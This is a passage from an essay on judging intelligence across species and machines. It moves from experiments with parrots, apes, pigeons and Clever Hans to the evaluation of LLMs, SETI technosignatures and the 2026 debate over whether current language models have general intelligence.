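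In *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes* (2004), the psychologist Josep Call hid food in one of two cups and let 30 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans choose between them. Sometimes he first let them look into a cup, and sometimes he shook it so that any food inside would rattle. As a group, the apes chose the cup with the food even when he had shown or shaken only the empty one. Control tests made it unlikely that they were just drawn to noisy cups or put off by silent ones, or that they had learned during the study to use the noise as a signal. Many other species also choose correctly when they see that one cup is empty.

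But an ape could choose correctly without expecting food in the other cup, just by avoiding cups it has seen to be empty. Call later tested this explanation with three cups and rejected it for great apes (*The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis does not explain great apes’ responses*).

In 2016, the psychologists Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey pointed out another possibility. An animal or a small child might think only "maybe A, maybe B". When A turns out to be empty, it crosses A off and is left with "maybe B". It then looks in B because that is the only place left, without being any more confident that the food is there. In the two-cup task, this leads to the same choice as the inference, so we can't tell which one the animal or child used from its correct choices, however many it makes.

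### Four cups and a parrot

Mody and Carey separated the two explanations by using two pairs of cups. The experimenter hides one reward in A or B and another in C or D, then shows that A is empty. Someone who makes the inference knows that B must contain a reward, while C and D each have a 50% chance. Someone who thinks only "maybe" about each of the three remaining cups will choose B about a third of the time. Choosing at random among those cups wins a reward two times out of three, so such a person has little incentive to find the right answer.

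The experimenters also used three cups, one on its own and two in a pair. They put one reward in the single cup and another in one of the paired cups. This version requires no inference, but it tests whether the participant prefers a certain reward to a 50% chance of one.

In *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot*, Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues (2018) gave both versions to Griffin, an African grey parrot who was about 20 years old at the start. He could name objects, colours and shapes in English but knew no word for "or" or "not". The table shows how often Griffin and the children in Mody and Carey's study chose the certain cup. Griffin's figures combine two rounds with three cups (53 of 60 trials) and three rounds with four cups (43 of 48).

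| | Three cups | Four cups |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| Children aged 3 | 60% | 58% |
| Children aged 5 | 72% | 76% |
| Griffin | 88% | 90% |
| Choosing at random among the possible cups | 33% | 33% |

Griffin did too well to have been choosing at random among the remaining possibilities. However, he might have learned the rule "choose the cup next to the empty one" without understanding why it works. This was a serious worry because he had already done about 60 trials with four cups in earlier attempts, which he failed because he preferred one colour or because an injured foot made it hard to reach one side.

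To test whether Griffin was using the rule, Pepperberg and colleagues mixed in eight trials with only one nut, and showed him an empty cup on the side without it. The rule would have led him to the cup beside the empty one, which he never chose. He went to the side with the nut six times and picked the cup he had been shown was empty twice. In another eight trials, they hid a nut on one side and a Skittle, a sweet he liked much more, on the other. They then showed him the empty cup on the nut's side, so he could choose between a certain nut and a 50% chance of the Skittle. He gambled on five of the eight, though the researchers had rigged two trials so that he would win. On the ordinary four-cup trials in the same series, he took the certain nut 15 times out of 16.

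These results were impressive, but they came from one bird with unusual training. Pepperberg and Hartsfield (2025) repeated the experiment with other grey parrots in *A test of inference by exclusion in grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*. In an article for the bird-food company Lafeber, Pepperberg writes that three more parrots, Pepper, Franco and Athena, did at least as well as five-year-olds.

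Pepperberg and colleagues don't claim to have proved that Griffin used logic. He may have kept something like a mental picture of each pair of cups and crossed out the empty one, without mental symbols for "or" and "not". That would not meet the strictest definitions of reasoning. But people often work out a seating plan with a sketch instead of sentences, and that is still considered reasoning. If Griffin used such a picture to get from "not here" to "certainly there", he did what the inference requires.

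The children's results also need explaining, since a two-year-old is hardly less intelligent than a parrot in every way. Griffin's excellent visual memory was an advantage, but memory can't fully explain the results, because the older children did as well with four cups as with three, although four are harder to remember. Small children may confuse a guess with knowledge. In one experiment, researchers showed three- and four-year-olds a toy frog and a toy lion and told them that one would go into a box out of their sight. When asked whether they would know which toy was in the box, the children all said yes. A child who guesses which cup of a pair has the reward, and then treats that guess as a fact, will choose the certain cup about half the time. That is close to the 47% for children aged two and a half with three cups, and to the 44% that apes scored on a similar problem.

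### Apes and toddlers on sixteen tasks

The cups test one kind of inference. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared a much wider range of abilities in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Ten tasks were about the physical world and six were about other individuals. The table gives the average share of correct answers overall and on some of the tasks.

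| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a reward as containers change places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying someone's solution to a problem | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Telling what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
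| Pointing to show someone where a reward is | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The percentages are comparable across a row but not down a column, because some tasks allowed a lucky guess and others didn't.

Herrmann and colleagues tested whether people simply have more "general intelligence" than apes, with better memory, faster learning and sounder inferences. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and far better on social ones, whereas greater general intelligence would have put them ahead by a similar margin on both. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, which later help children acquire nearly everything else.

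The comparison was not entirely fair. The experimenter was human, so only the children were learning from their own species. The children also had a parent in the room. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies had found no sign that using a human experimenter made a difference, and that the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects. This makes shyness a less likely explanation for the gap, but it can't rule out that a chimpanzee learns more readily from another chimpanzee.

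### Ayumu's memory

The best-known case of an animal beating people is a memory test at Kyoto University, reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007). The researchers taught six chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the test, five numerals appeared for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee or person had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. Random touching would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

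Ayumu, a young male chimpanzee, performed best in Inoue and Matsuzawa's test of memory for numerals. When the numerals stayed on the screen for 650 milliseconds, he and nine university students did about equally well. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen, the students got far fewer right, while Ayumu was as accurate as before, at roughly 80%. His mother, Ai, did worse than the average student. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better memory for numerals than human adults.

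But Ayumu had practised similar tasks for a long time, while each student had only one session of 50 trials. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reported that two people's accuracy rose to match Ayumu's with practice. In 2010 the psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two trained students had clearly beaten him.

The original comparison was therefore between an expert chimpanzee and human beginners. There is no longer good evidence that chimpanzees have a special kind of memory, but Ayumu's skill is still real even though people can match it. He doesn't need to beat humans to count as intelligent, so the reply doesn't affect whether he does.

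### Pigeons and the Monty Hall problem

Pigeons have beaten people at the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle. A contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty one of the other two doors and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is right only one time in three, and whenever that choice is wrong, the remaining door has the prize. Most people stay with their first choice, believing that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize.

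In 2010 the psychologists Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder published a study of pigeons playing a version of the Monty Hall problem, in which switching doors doubles the chance of winning. Three lit keys served as doors and grain as the prize. The birds switched in about 36% of trials on the first day and about 96% after a month. After 200 rounds, students still switched only about two-thirds of the time. When Herbranson and Schroeder changed the odds so that staying won more often, the pigeons adjusted too.

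A pigeon can learn to switch doors in the Monty Hall problem because switching brings grain more often, much as Thorndike's cat learned to pull the loop, so its success doesn't show that pigeons reason about probability better than people. The students probably did worse because they reasoned from a wrong theory about the two remaining doors. If intelligence meant getting this puzzle right, the pigeon would count as more intelligent, even though a student who mistakenly argues that the chances are equal is plainly reasoning and the pigeon may not be.

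Someone who understands the puzzle will switch from the first round. The pigeons took weeks to learn to switch, so a one-round test would reverse the result.

### Clever for a dog

These results make it hard to rank animals on a single scale with humans at the top. On the physical tasks, the chimpanzees were better than the children at using a stick but worse at interpreting noises, so their ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted, as it does with machines. Dogs and apes are hard to rank for the same reason. Brauer, Kaminski and colleagues found in *Making inferences about the location of hidden food* that dogs were especially good at using human signals, such as pointing, while chimpanzees and bonobos were better with physical clues, such as the noise of food in a shaken cup.

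The weighting of different tasks doesn't always matter. Adult humans outperform chimpanzees on so many cognitive tasks that almost any reasonable weighting puts humans ahead, even if they occasionally lose at a memory game.

Animals of the same species are often easier to compare, because they have similar senses, bodies and interests. Chaser, a border collie in South Carolina, learned the names of 1,022 toys over three years. She was extremely clever for a dog, though a child of six knows many more words. In 2016 the researchers Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams reported on 68 border collies that had taken several tests, such as finding a way round a barrier to reach food. Dogs that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as people do. One could therefore give a border collie something like an IQ, with 100 for the average collie. A dog with an IQ of 80 would be rather slow for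 a collie, but it would still learn its name and find its way home, and nobody would call it non-intelligent.

### An exaggerated picture of human thought

Morgan's canon guards against overestimating how similar animals' minds are to ours. Buckner argues that researchers also need to guard against the opposite mistake, which he calls *anthropofabulation*. They make it when they set the standard for a vague psychological word at the human level and also exaggerate how well humans usually do. Animals fail the resulting standard, and people would often fail it too if anybody tested them.

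His main example is "theory of mind", the ability to understand what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees take some account of what a rival can see when they compete for food, but they have mostly failed when the task requires cooperation. Researchers on both sides accept these results. Some say chimpanzees have a limited theory of mind. Sceptics such as the psychologist Daniel Povinelli say they have none, because a real theory of mind would let them reason about mental states in all sorts of situations. Chimpanzees might instead be reacting to visible cues, such as which way a face is turned.

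Buckner points out that more experiments can't settle the dispute, since part of it is about where to set the cut-off for a vague term. He also quotes Povinelli's own admission that people don't use this kind of abstract reasoning in most everyday dealings with one another. We tend to notice that somebody is angry from their face and voice, without working out a theory. If that is right, the sceptics' standard is based on what people do at their best, which reveals little about what they usually do or what they may share with chimpanzees.

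The same thing happens with memory. Some psychologists argue that animals can't remember events because they can't mentally replay them as conscious experiences. But Buckner cites evidence that people partly reconstruct their memories, and sometimes vividly remember things that never happened.

Buckner adapts a remedy from the philosopher David Hume, who complained in 1739 that theories of the mind often assume a subtlety of thought beyond animals, children and even ordinary adults. Buckner argues that a standard should be fair to both humans and animals, and that we should be as sceptical about people's performance as about animals'. For example, if we suspect that a chimpanzee succeeded at a task by following a simple cue, we should consider whether a child did too.

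This doesn't prove that chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Buckner also accepts that researchers who want to know what is unique to humans have good reason to study the most demanding forms of an ability, but he objects to calling only those forms genuine. One study of LLMs makes the same mistake by defining reasoning as a chain of steps that are all valid. Requiring a machine to match the average human is a milder case, because it sets the standard at the human level but needn't exaggerate that level.

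### Clever Hans

An animal can also pass a test that seems fair by using a cue that nobody noticed. In 1904 crowds in Berlin went to see a horse, Clever Hans, who answered questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, tell the time, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. Many people suspected his trainer was signalling to him, but he could still answer correctly with the trainer away, and an official inquiry found no trickery.

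The psychologist Oskar Pfungst changed the conditions one at a time. Hans got the answer wrong when the questioner didn't know it, or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst worked out that people unknowingly tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and that Hans used this as his cue to stop. Even after discovering these signals, Pfungst couldn't fully suppress his own.

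Pfungst's experiments refuted the claim that Hans could do arithmetic, but they left open how intelligent he was. People often tell the story as the exposure of a stupid horse, yet Hans had learned from experience to read tiny movements in strangers' faces, which easily meets Romanes's criterion and is more than most people can do.

### The same controls for machines

In *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a 2025 talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell proposed that researchers test AI systems the way psychologists test animals and babies. She has since repeated the proposal, including in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which presents Hans as a warning. *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar proposal.

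Mitchell's written version of the talk, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, sets out six principles. Researchers should watch for their tendency to see human traits in other things, and design experiments that test rival explanations. They should vary the questions, look into how a system gets its answers, distinguish what it can do from what it does in a test, and study its mistakes.

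Mitchell illustrates the search for rival explanations with an experiment on babies. In 2007 psychologists showed infants a puppet struggling up a hill, which one character helped and another pushed down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kindness. In 2012 another group noticed that the puppet bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, after it had been pushed down, the infants tended to choose the character that pushed it. The first group objected to details of the new version. In 2024 a repeat of the original experiment in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this patient argument.

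Mitchell's group applied such controls to LLMs and found some cues of the kind Hans had used. In one puzzle, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver must work out what "pqrs" should change to. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on puzzles like this. Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis then gave people and GPT models the same puzzles with an invented alphabet, in which some letters had changed places or symbols had replaced the letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse, which suggests that the models had relied partly on familiarity with the ordinary alphabet.

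In another study, OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models solved visual puzzles by finding the rule that turned one coloured grid into another. The models received the grids as numbers, such as 8 for light blue. When they produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of their other rules used properties of the numbers themselves, which meant nothing in the puzzle and which people couldn't see. The study is good evidence that the scores overstated how well the models had grasped ideas such as "horizontal" and "inside". The models could still have been reasoning, because working out an unintended rule that fits all the examples is an inference, much as reading faces was a skill.

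Controls can also show that a test underestimates its subject's ability. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months don't search for a hidden toy, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later researchers argued that the babies may know this but forget to search or be unable to coordinate the movements. Griffin failed even the easy three-cup task while his foot was injured, though the injury presumably didn't affect his understanding of probability. Similarly, Mitchell's group found that models sometimes stated the right rule for a picture but drew the wrong grid because they had misjudged its size.

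Some of these methods work better on machines than on animals. Researchers can give a model the same problem a thousand times without tiring it or letting it learn from earlier attempts, and they can alter its internal states, as in the experiment that replaced Texas with California. Pfungst's most important control was using questioners who didn't know the answer. A problem that nobody has solved, as VP ≠ VNP was, meets that condition well.

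Morgan's canon is harder to apply to LLMs because it assumes a scale from lower to higher processes. Biologists can partly justify that scale by how animals evolved and develop, but an LLM has no such history. No dog can recall a passage from an obscure textbook, yet this may be the simplest thing an LLM does, so a researcher can't assume that what is simple for an animal is also simple for a machine.

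### Language models in rodent mazes

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) compared LLMs directly with animals by giving 13 models text versions of nine laboratory tasks for rats and mice. The models saw a map made of typed characters and could move forward, turn or stay put. Nobody told them what the task was, so they had to work it out from rewards, as a rat does in a new maze.

Random actions succeeded in 38% of trials on average. The best smaller, freely available model reached 68%, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 86.7%. Bugaud estimates from published experiments that rodents would reach about 79%. In one task, the player must collect food from four arms of an eight-arm maze without entering any arm twice, which requires remembering where it has been. Rodents manage this about 70% of the time. The best freely available model managed it 10% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time.

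These figures don't show that Claude is more intelligent than a mouse. The rodents did different versions of the tasks under different rules, and Bugaud counted each model's best result from three ways of drawing the map. The text version of the water maze also contains a cue of the kind Pfungst studied. In the real maze, a mouse has to find a platform hidden under the surface and remember where it is, but in the text version a symbol on the map marks the platform. Bugaud found that a simple program succeeds every time by taking the shortest route to the symbol, without remembering anything.

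A basic learning program scored almost perfectly at pressing a lever for a reward and at escaping a shock after a warning, but it scored zero in the mazes that test spatial learning. Learning to press the lever was enough to meet Romanes's criterion. If a rat had these results, an experimenter would conclude that it could learn simple associations, and would check whether it could see the maze properly before deciding that it couldn't learn its way around.

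## Recognising intelligence in extraterrestrials and machines

An experimenter can put a rat or an LLM in a maze and change the conditions until only one explanation of its behaviour is left. Astronomers searching for intelligent life on other planets can't experiment on it, and they don't know what it looks like, what it wants or whether it exists. They can only look for something that would probably not exist unless an intelligent being had made it.

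### Signs of technology

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) mainly looks for technosignatures, which are signs of technology that telescopes could detect from far away, such as laser pulses or very narrow-band radio signals. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) traces the word to the astronomer Jill Tarter, who wrote in 2007 that such signs would permit us to "infer the existence, at least at some time, of intelligent technologists". The technologists might be long dead by the time we detect a signal, since it can take thousands of years to arrive.

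*Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018) turns this working test into a definition, in which the "intelligence" in SETI means the ability to deliberately engineer technology that astronomers might detect. The committee warns that intelligence is a much broader idea than technology, and advises against using the two words as synonyms elsewhere. *Taxonomy and Jargon in SETI as an Interdisciplinary Field of Study* (2018) suggests that "Search for Extraterrestrial Technologies" might be a better name, but accepts that it is too late to rename the field.

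A signal is evidence of intelligence only to the extent that natural causes can be ruled out. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a research student at Cambridge, found radio pulses that repeated every 1.3 seconds. She and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, half-jokingly labelled their source LGM-1, for "little green men". The source turned out to be a spinning star. The episode illustrates the same caution as Morgan's canon, which is to rule out the duller explanation before choosing the more exciting one.

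Some searches also rely on guesses about how aliens reason. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (2026), which describes the SETI Institute's largest campaign with the Allen Telescope Array in California, uses an idea from game theory called a Schelling point. Two people who have to meet in a city but can't contact each other might both go to the main station at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. Aliens in the direction of the anti-solar point, which is directly opposite the Sun in the sky, could see the Earth pass in front of the Sun. Both sides might therefore think of that direction as a good place for us to look, and of the Earth's passage as a good time for the aliens to send a signal. Aliens who reasoned this way would have to think about what we think, which Povinelli doubts chimpanzees can do.

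### Intelligence without radio

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote an equation for *N*, the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect. *The Drake Equation and the Fermi Paradox*, a chapter for university students, defines its terms. Multiplied together, they give

*N* = *R*∗ × *f*ₚ × *η*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*

- *R*∗ is the rate at which stars like the Sun form in the galaxy.
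- *f*ₚ is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- *η*ₑ is the number of planets per such star with the right conditions for life.
- *f*ₗ is the fraction of these planets where life develops.
- *f*ᵢ is the fraction of planets with life where intelligence emerges.
- *f*꜀ is the fraction of intelligent life that develops communicating technology.
- *L* is how long communicating civilisations last.

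The equation has separate terms for intelligence and for radio, although SETI's definition combines them. This makes a large difference to what astronomers can conclude from silence. Suppose that life begins on one new planet every ten years and that communicating civilisations last 10,000 years. If half of the planets with life produce intelligence, but only 2% of intelligent species develop radio, then

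*N* = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 10

If only 1% of the planets produce intelligence, but every intelligent species develops radio, then

*N* = 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 × 10,000 = 10

A radio search would find the same number of civilisations in both galaxies, though intelligence arises fifty times as often in the first.

A test that looks for radio signals would have missed intelligence on Earth for most of human history. DeMarines (2026), in *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence*, imagines an observer who has monitored the Earth from a distance since it formed. The observer would have seen life change the atmosphere billions of years ago, but would have detected powerful radio signals only in about the last hundred years. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, so the test would have missed Isaac Newton and the people who invented farming, writing and geometry.

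Passing the test also takes a whole society. Hardly anyone alive today could build a radio telescope alone from raw ore. An average human living alone on a planet would be undetectable, however well that person could reason. The Planetary Report (1996) says on its cover page that ravens make tools, yet only one form of life on Earth has built radio telescopes. A confirmed signal would therefore be excellent evidence of intelligence in the threshold sense, but silence is no evidence that a planet lacks it.

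DeMarines wants astrobiologists to study the traces that minds leave before they have radio, and calls them "noosignatures". An archaeologist can recognise a worked flint without knowing who made it or why. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old. One possible measure is the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from its parts if anything already built can be reused. The string ABABABAB takes three steps (AB, then ABAB, then the whole), while ABCDEFGH takes seven. Objects with a very high index are unlikely to form by chance.

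DeMarines acknowledges that nobody has yet applied this measure systematically to tools. It also seems better suited to detecting life than to detecting thought. A spider's web and a living cell both have long histories of construction, but nobody had to work out how to build either. Telescopes also cannot see an object as small as a flint tool on another planet.

### Minsky's counting machines

If a signal did arrive, we might not be able to understand it. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argues that we probably could, at least in part, because aliens would think similarly to us. He calls his arguments "very weak", but they are ingenious.

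Every creature has limited time, space and materials, so it needs a way to represent its situation and plan what to do. Minsky thinks this forces minds to divide the world into objects, causes and goals. Fifty features that can each be present or absent allow 2⁵⁰ different scenes, about a quadrillion. A creature that took in every scene as an undivided whole would almost never see the same thing twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. Recognising a tiger as an object lets a creature use what it learned from earlier tigers.

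The other argument, which he calls sparseness, is that some ideas have no simple alternatives. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow once set out to examine every possible Turing machine (a theoretical computer that follows rules for reading and writing symbols), starting with the simplest. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their data and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one.

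Minsky infers that any mind that develops by trying simple processes will come across exactly our arithmetic early on. He invites the reader to invent a number system that leaves out 4. If 2 + 2 is now 5, then 5, 7 and 9 must all be even. Once the system is consistent again, the numbers have the same properties as before under new names.

This is persuasive for arithmetic but less so for objects, causes and goals, where Minsky only suspects that something similar holds. He also limits the conclusion to fairly early stages of mental evolution, because very advanced aliens might have concerns we couldn't understand. The argument also doesn't work in reverse. Sharing our arithmetic is not a sign that something thinks, since pocket calculators share it too.

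Minsky declines to define "intelligence" precisely. He uses the word for the ability to solve hard problems, like those a species must solve to build spaceships. He imagines a critic who asks about corals, which build reefs larger than the pyramids. Minsky replies that "speed is what distinguishes intelligence", because evolution needed a trillion bird-years to discover flight and people needed only hundreds of person-years. But speed can't be the whole difference, because a creature that thought a thousand times more slowly than we do would still be thinking. Minsky's other, better reply is that the inherited machinery with which a beaver builds a dam can't solve a wide range of new problems.

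### Elephants' noses

Many biologists doubt that there are extraterrestrials we could talk to. In *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964), the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that humans, like any other species, are a quirk of evolution on Earth, and that we shouldn't expect to find anything like them elsewhere. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), Lineweaver supports Simpson's view with fossil evidence. He uses "human-like intelligence" to mean the ability to build and operate radio telescopes.

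The astronomer Carl Sagan had replied to this kind of argument that SETI is looking for "functional equivalents" of humans, meaning any creatures that can build radio telescopes, rather than for humanoids. He argued that many routes to such creatures, each unlikely, may add up to a good chance. Sagan also thought it is better to be smart than stupid, and that fossils show a trend towards intelligence. The biologist Ernst Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants have done very well without intelligence. Of more than 28 major groups of animals, he wrote, only the one that includes vertebrates had evolved it, with octopuses and their relatives as a doubtful second case.

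Drake, too, told Lineweaver that brains have grown steadily over evolution. Lineweaver replies that this trend is an illusion that comes from choosing a feature in which humans are extreme and tracing it back through their ancestry. The same method applied to elephants would show noses growing steadily longer for 200 million years. In most other lineages, nose length and relative brain size have stayed about the same. Dolphins did evolve large brains independently, but they have had them for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope, and they inherited the beginnings of a brain from an ancestor they share with us but not with aliens.

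His case against a general trend is strong. He also argues that Sagan's "functional equivalents" are an imaginary group, because humans are its only known members and none of our closest relatives belongs to it. This is less convincing, because Earth is the only planet known to have life, and nobody concludes that "planets with life" is an imaginary group. The first species to build a radio telescope will also look unique until a second one does.

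*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) also questions how unique humans are. The hard-steps model treats human-like intelligence as the result of several very unlikely events. The reassessment points to tool use in crows and other animals, though it grants that humans are much more inventive with them. It adds that Earth might have had two species with human-like intelligence, though closely related ones, if they had been able to coexist. Neanderthals are the obvious candidate for the second species.

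Lineweaver's evidence bears mostly on the combined chance of intelligence *and* technology, and does not suggest that intelligence in the threshold sense is rare. Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived about 600 million years ago and presumably had little intelligence. If octopuses have some intelligence, it has probably evolved at least twice on Earth, whereas radio has appeared once.

He and Minsky could both be right. Radio telescopes may be extremely rare in the galaxy, while anyone who builds one has to understand arithmetic and cause and effect much as we do.

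### The alien on the radio

People already exchange messages with nonhuman systems and disagree about what to infer from the answers. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that current LLMs have general intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. Feser gave his definition of intelligence in reply to this article.

Chen and colleagues' commentary, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, starts from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. But people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it calculates better than any human.

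We judge that other people are intelligent from their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues apply the same method to machines. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
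- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged in February 2026 that the leading LLMs had reached the first two levels. They don't require the third, because very few people reach it. They also don't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a mind built like ours. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

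Some critics say that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people apply this requirement only to AI, since they would attribute intelligence to a disembodied alien that communicated by radio. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who later in life interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, finds something "shifty" in defining general intelligence by what humans can do, as the commentary does, and then calling it anthropocentric bias to include controlling a body among those abilities. Story grants that the alien might be intelligent, but argues that if it lacks some core human abilities, it doesn't have general intelligence as the commentary defines it. Another commenter, Will Conner, also objects that the example supports a claim about intelligence, while the article's conclusion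 is about *general* intelligence.

Chen and colleagues can partly answer this from their own definition, which requires the ability to do almost all *cognitive* tasks. They hold that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence, and an alien without a body could still do mathematics, tell stories and give advice. But Story is right that two standards are involved. Suppose a different alien sends us brilliant mathematics but can't follow a story, recognise a joke or make sense of human motives. It fails at a large share of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, yet nobody would conclude that it wasn't intelligent. The radio example therefore works well for the threshold sense of intelligence, but it can't establish that something has a human range of abilities.

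Chen and colleagues' commentary treats goals similarly. It compares LLMs, which mostly act only when asked, to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when consulted. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* objects that general intelligence includes deciding what is worth doing, and that a system without its own goals is only a versatile tool. Another replies that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them when an approach fails, and that companies prefer models with predictable aims. A simpler answer is that an accountant who does only what her clients ask still needs intelligence to do it. Choosing good goals may be a further sign of intelligence, but a person can reason well towards a goal that someone else chose.

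### How the thing was made

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. On Daily Nous and Leiter Reports, he points out that a large enough look-up table, like Block's, could do any task that involves typed questions and answers. He also denies that it is biased to judge humans and machines differently when they give the same answers. We know that other people have brains like ours and went through childhood and school, so they probably produce their answers in roughly the way we do, unless they are cheating with a phone.

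Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. In a grocery shop, you can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but you couldn't if you knew that many people had spent years making things that look like apples.

A small calculation supports his point. Suppose a student who understands a topic answers an exam question correctly 90% of the time, and a student who doesn't understand it does so 10% of the time. A correct answer is then nine times as likely from the student who understands. Now suppose a machine has read thousands of similar answers and would therefore get the question right 80% of the time without understanding anything. If understanding would raise this to 90%, a correct answer is only 1.125 times as likely with understanding as without it, so it provides almost no evidence that the machine understands.

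The calculation also shows how to get better evidence. If a question is so new that reading old answers would hardly help, a correct reply from the machine can be as informative as one from the student. Proving VP ≠ VNP was a problem of that kind. Knowing how a machine works can also provide evidence of its intelligence, as it did when researchers found that an LLM went from Dallas to Texas before it reached Austin.

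When another commenter asked whether any performance could persuade him, Maudlin said that output alone never could. He is right if he means that output can't prove intelligence, but it can still be strong evidence. He also wrote that LLMs show how small an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can be. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question.

Maudlin would be readier to believe that a silicon-based alien was intelligent than that an LLM was, because the alien would presumably have evolved rather than been built by engineers. But suppose we received a signal from a machine that alien engineers had built, and it discussed prime numbers with us. It would never have read anything a human wrote, so it couldn't be copying our answers. Learning that it was built should make us curious about how it works, but would give us little reason to think its replies were an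 imitation. An LLM's fluent conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence mainly because the LLM was trained on human writing.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) contrasts human intelligence, a natural phenomenon that nobody fully understands, with LLMs, which engineers designed and which work on a known principle, predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this principle already explains what LLMs do, so there is no need to suppose that they understand anything. To establish AGI, he would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

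This requirement is too strong, because no machine whose makers understood it completely could meet it. Turing noticed in 1948 that people are reluctant to see intelligence in what they can explain, and the requirement turns that reluctance into a rule. Knowing how engineers trained a model is also different from knowing what it learned to do. Similarly, knowing that natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners to reproduce doesn't explain how anyone proves a theorem. Bergen, one of the four who wrote the commentary, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

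### "Statistical approximation"

*Nature* also published a reply by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. In the abstract, they accuse those who announce AGI of confusing "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations with intelligence itself". Marcus gives a longer version of the argument in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

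Part of it concerns performance. The three argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, which high scores on standard tests don't demonstrate. Developers can train models on questions like those in the test, and a chatbot such as Eugene Goostman could fool judges with conversational tricks. They also write that LLMs lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. They describe the mathematical results known at the time as rapid searches through existing techniques.

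These doubts were fair early in 2026, but some have since weakened. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of games it had never seen, and specialists found some of the methods in the new complexity proofs bizarre, so it is hard to describe the proofs as a recombination of familiar tricks. It is still reasonable to ask whether LLMs are reliable enough in ordinary work, though that is mostly a question about *how* intelligent they are.

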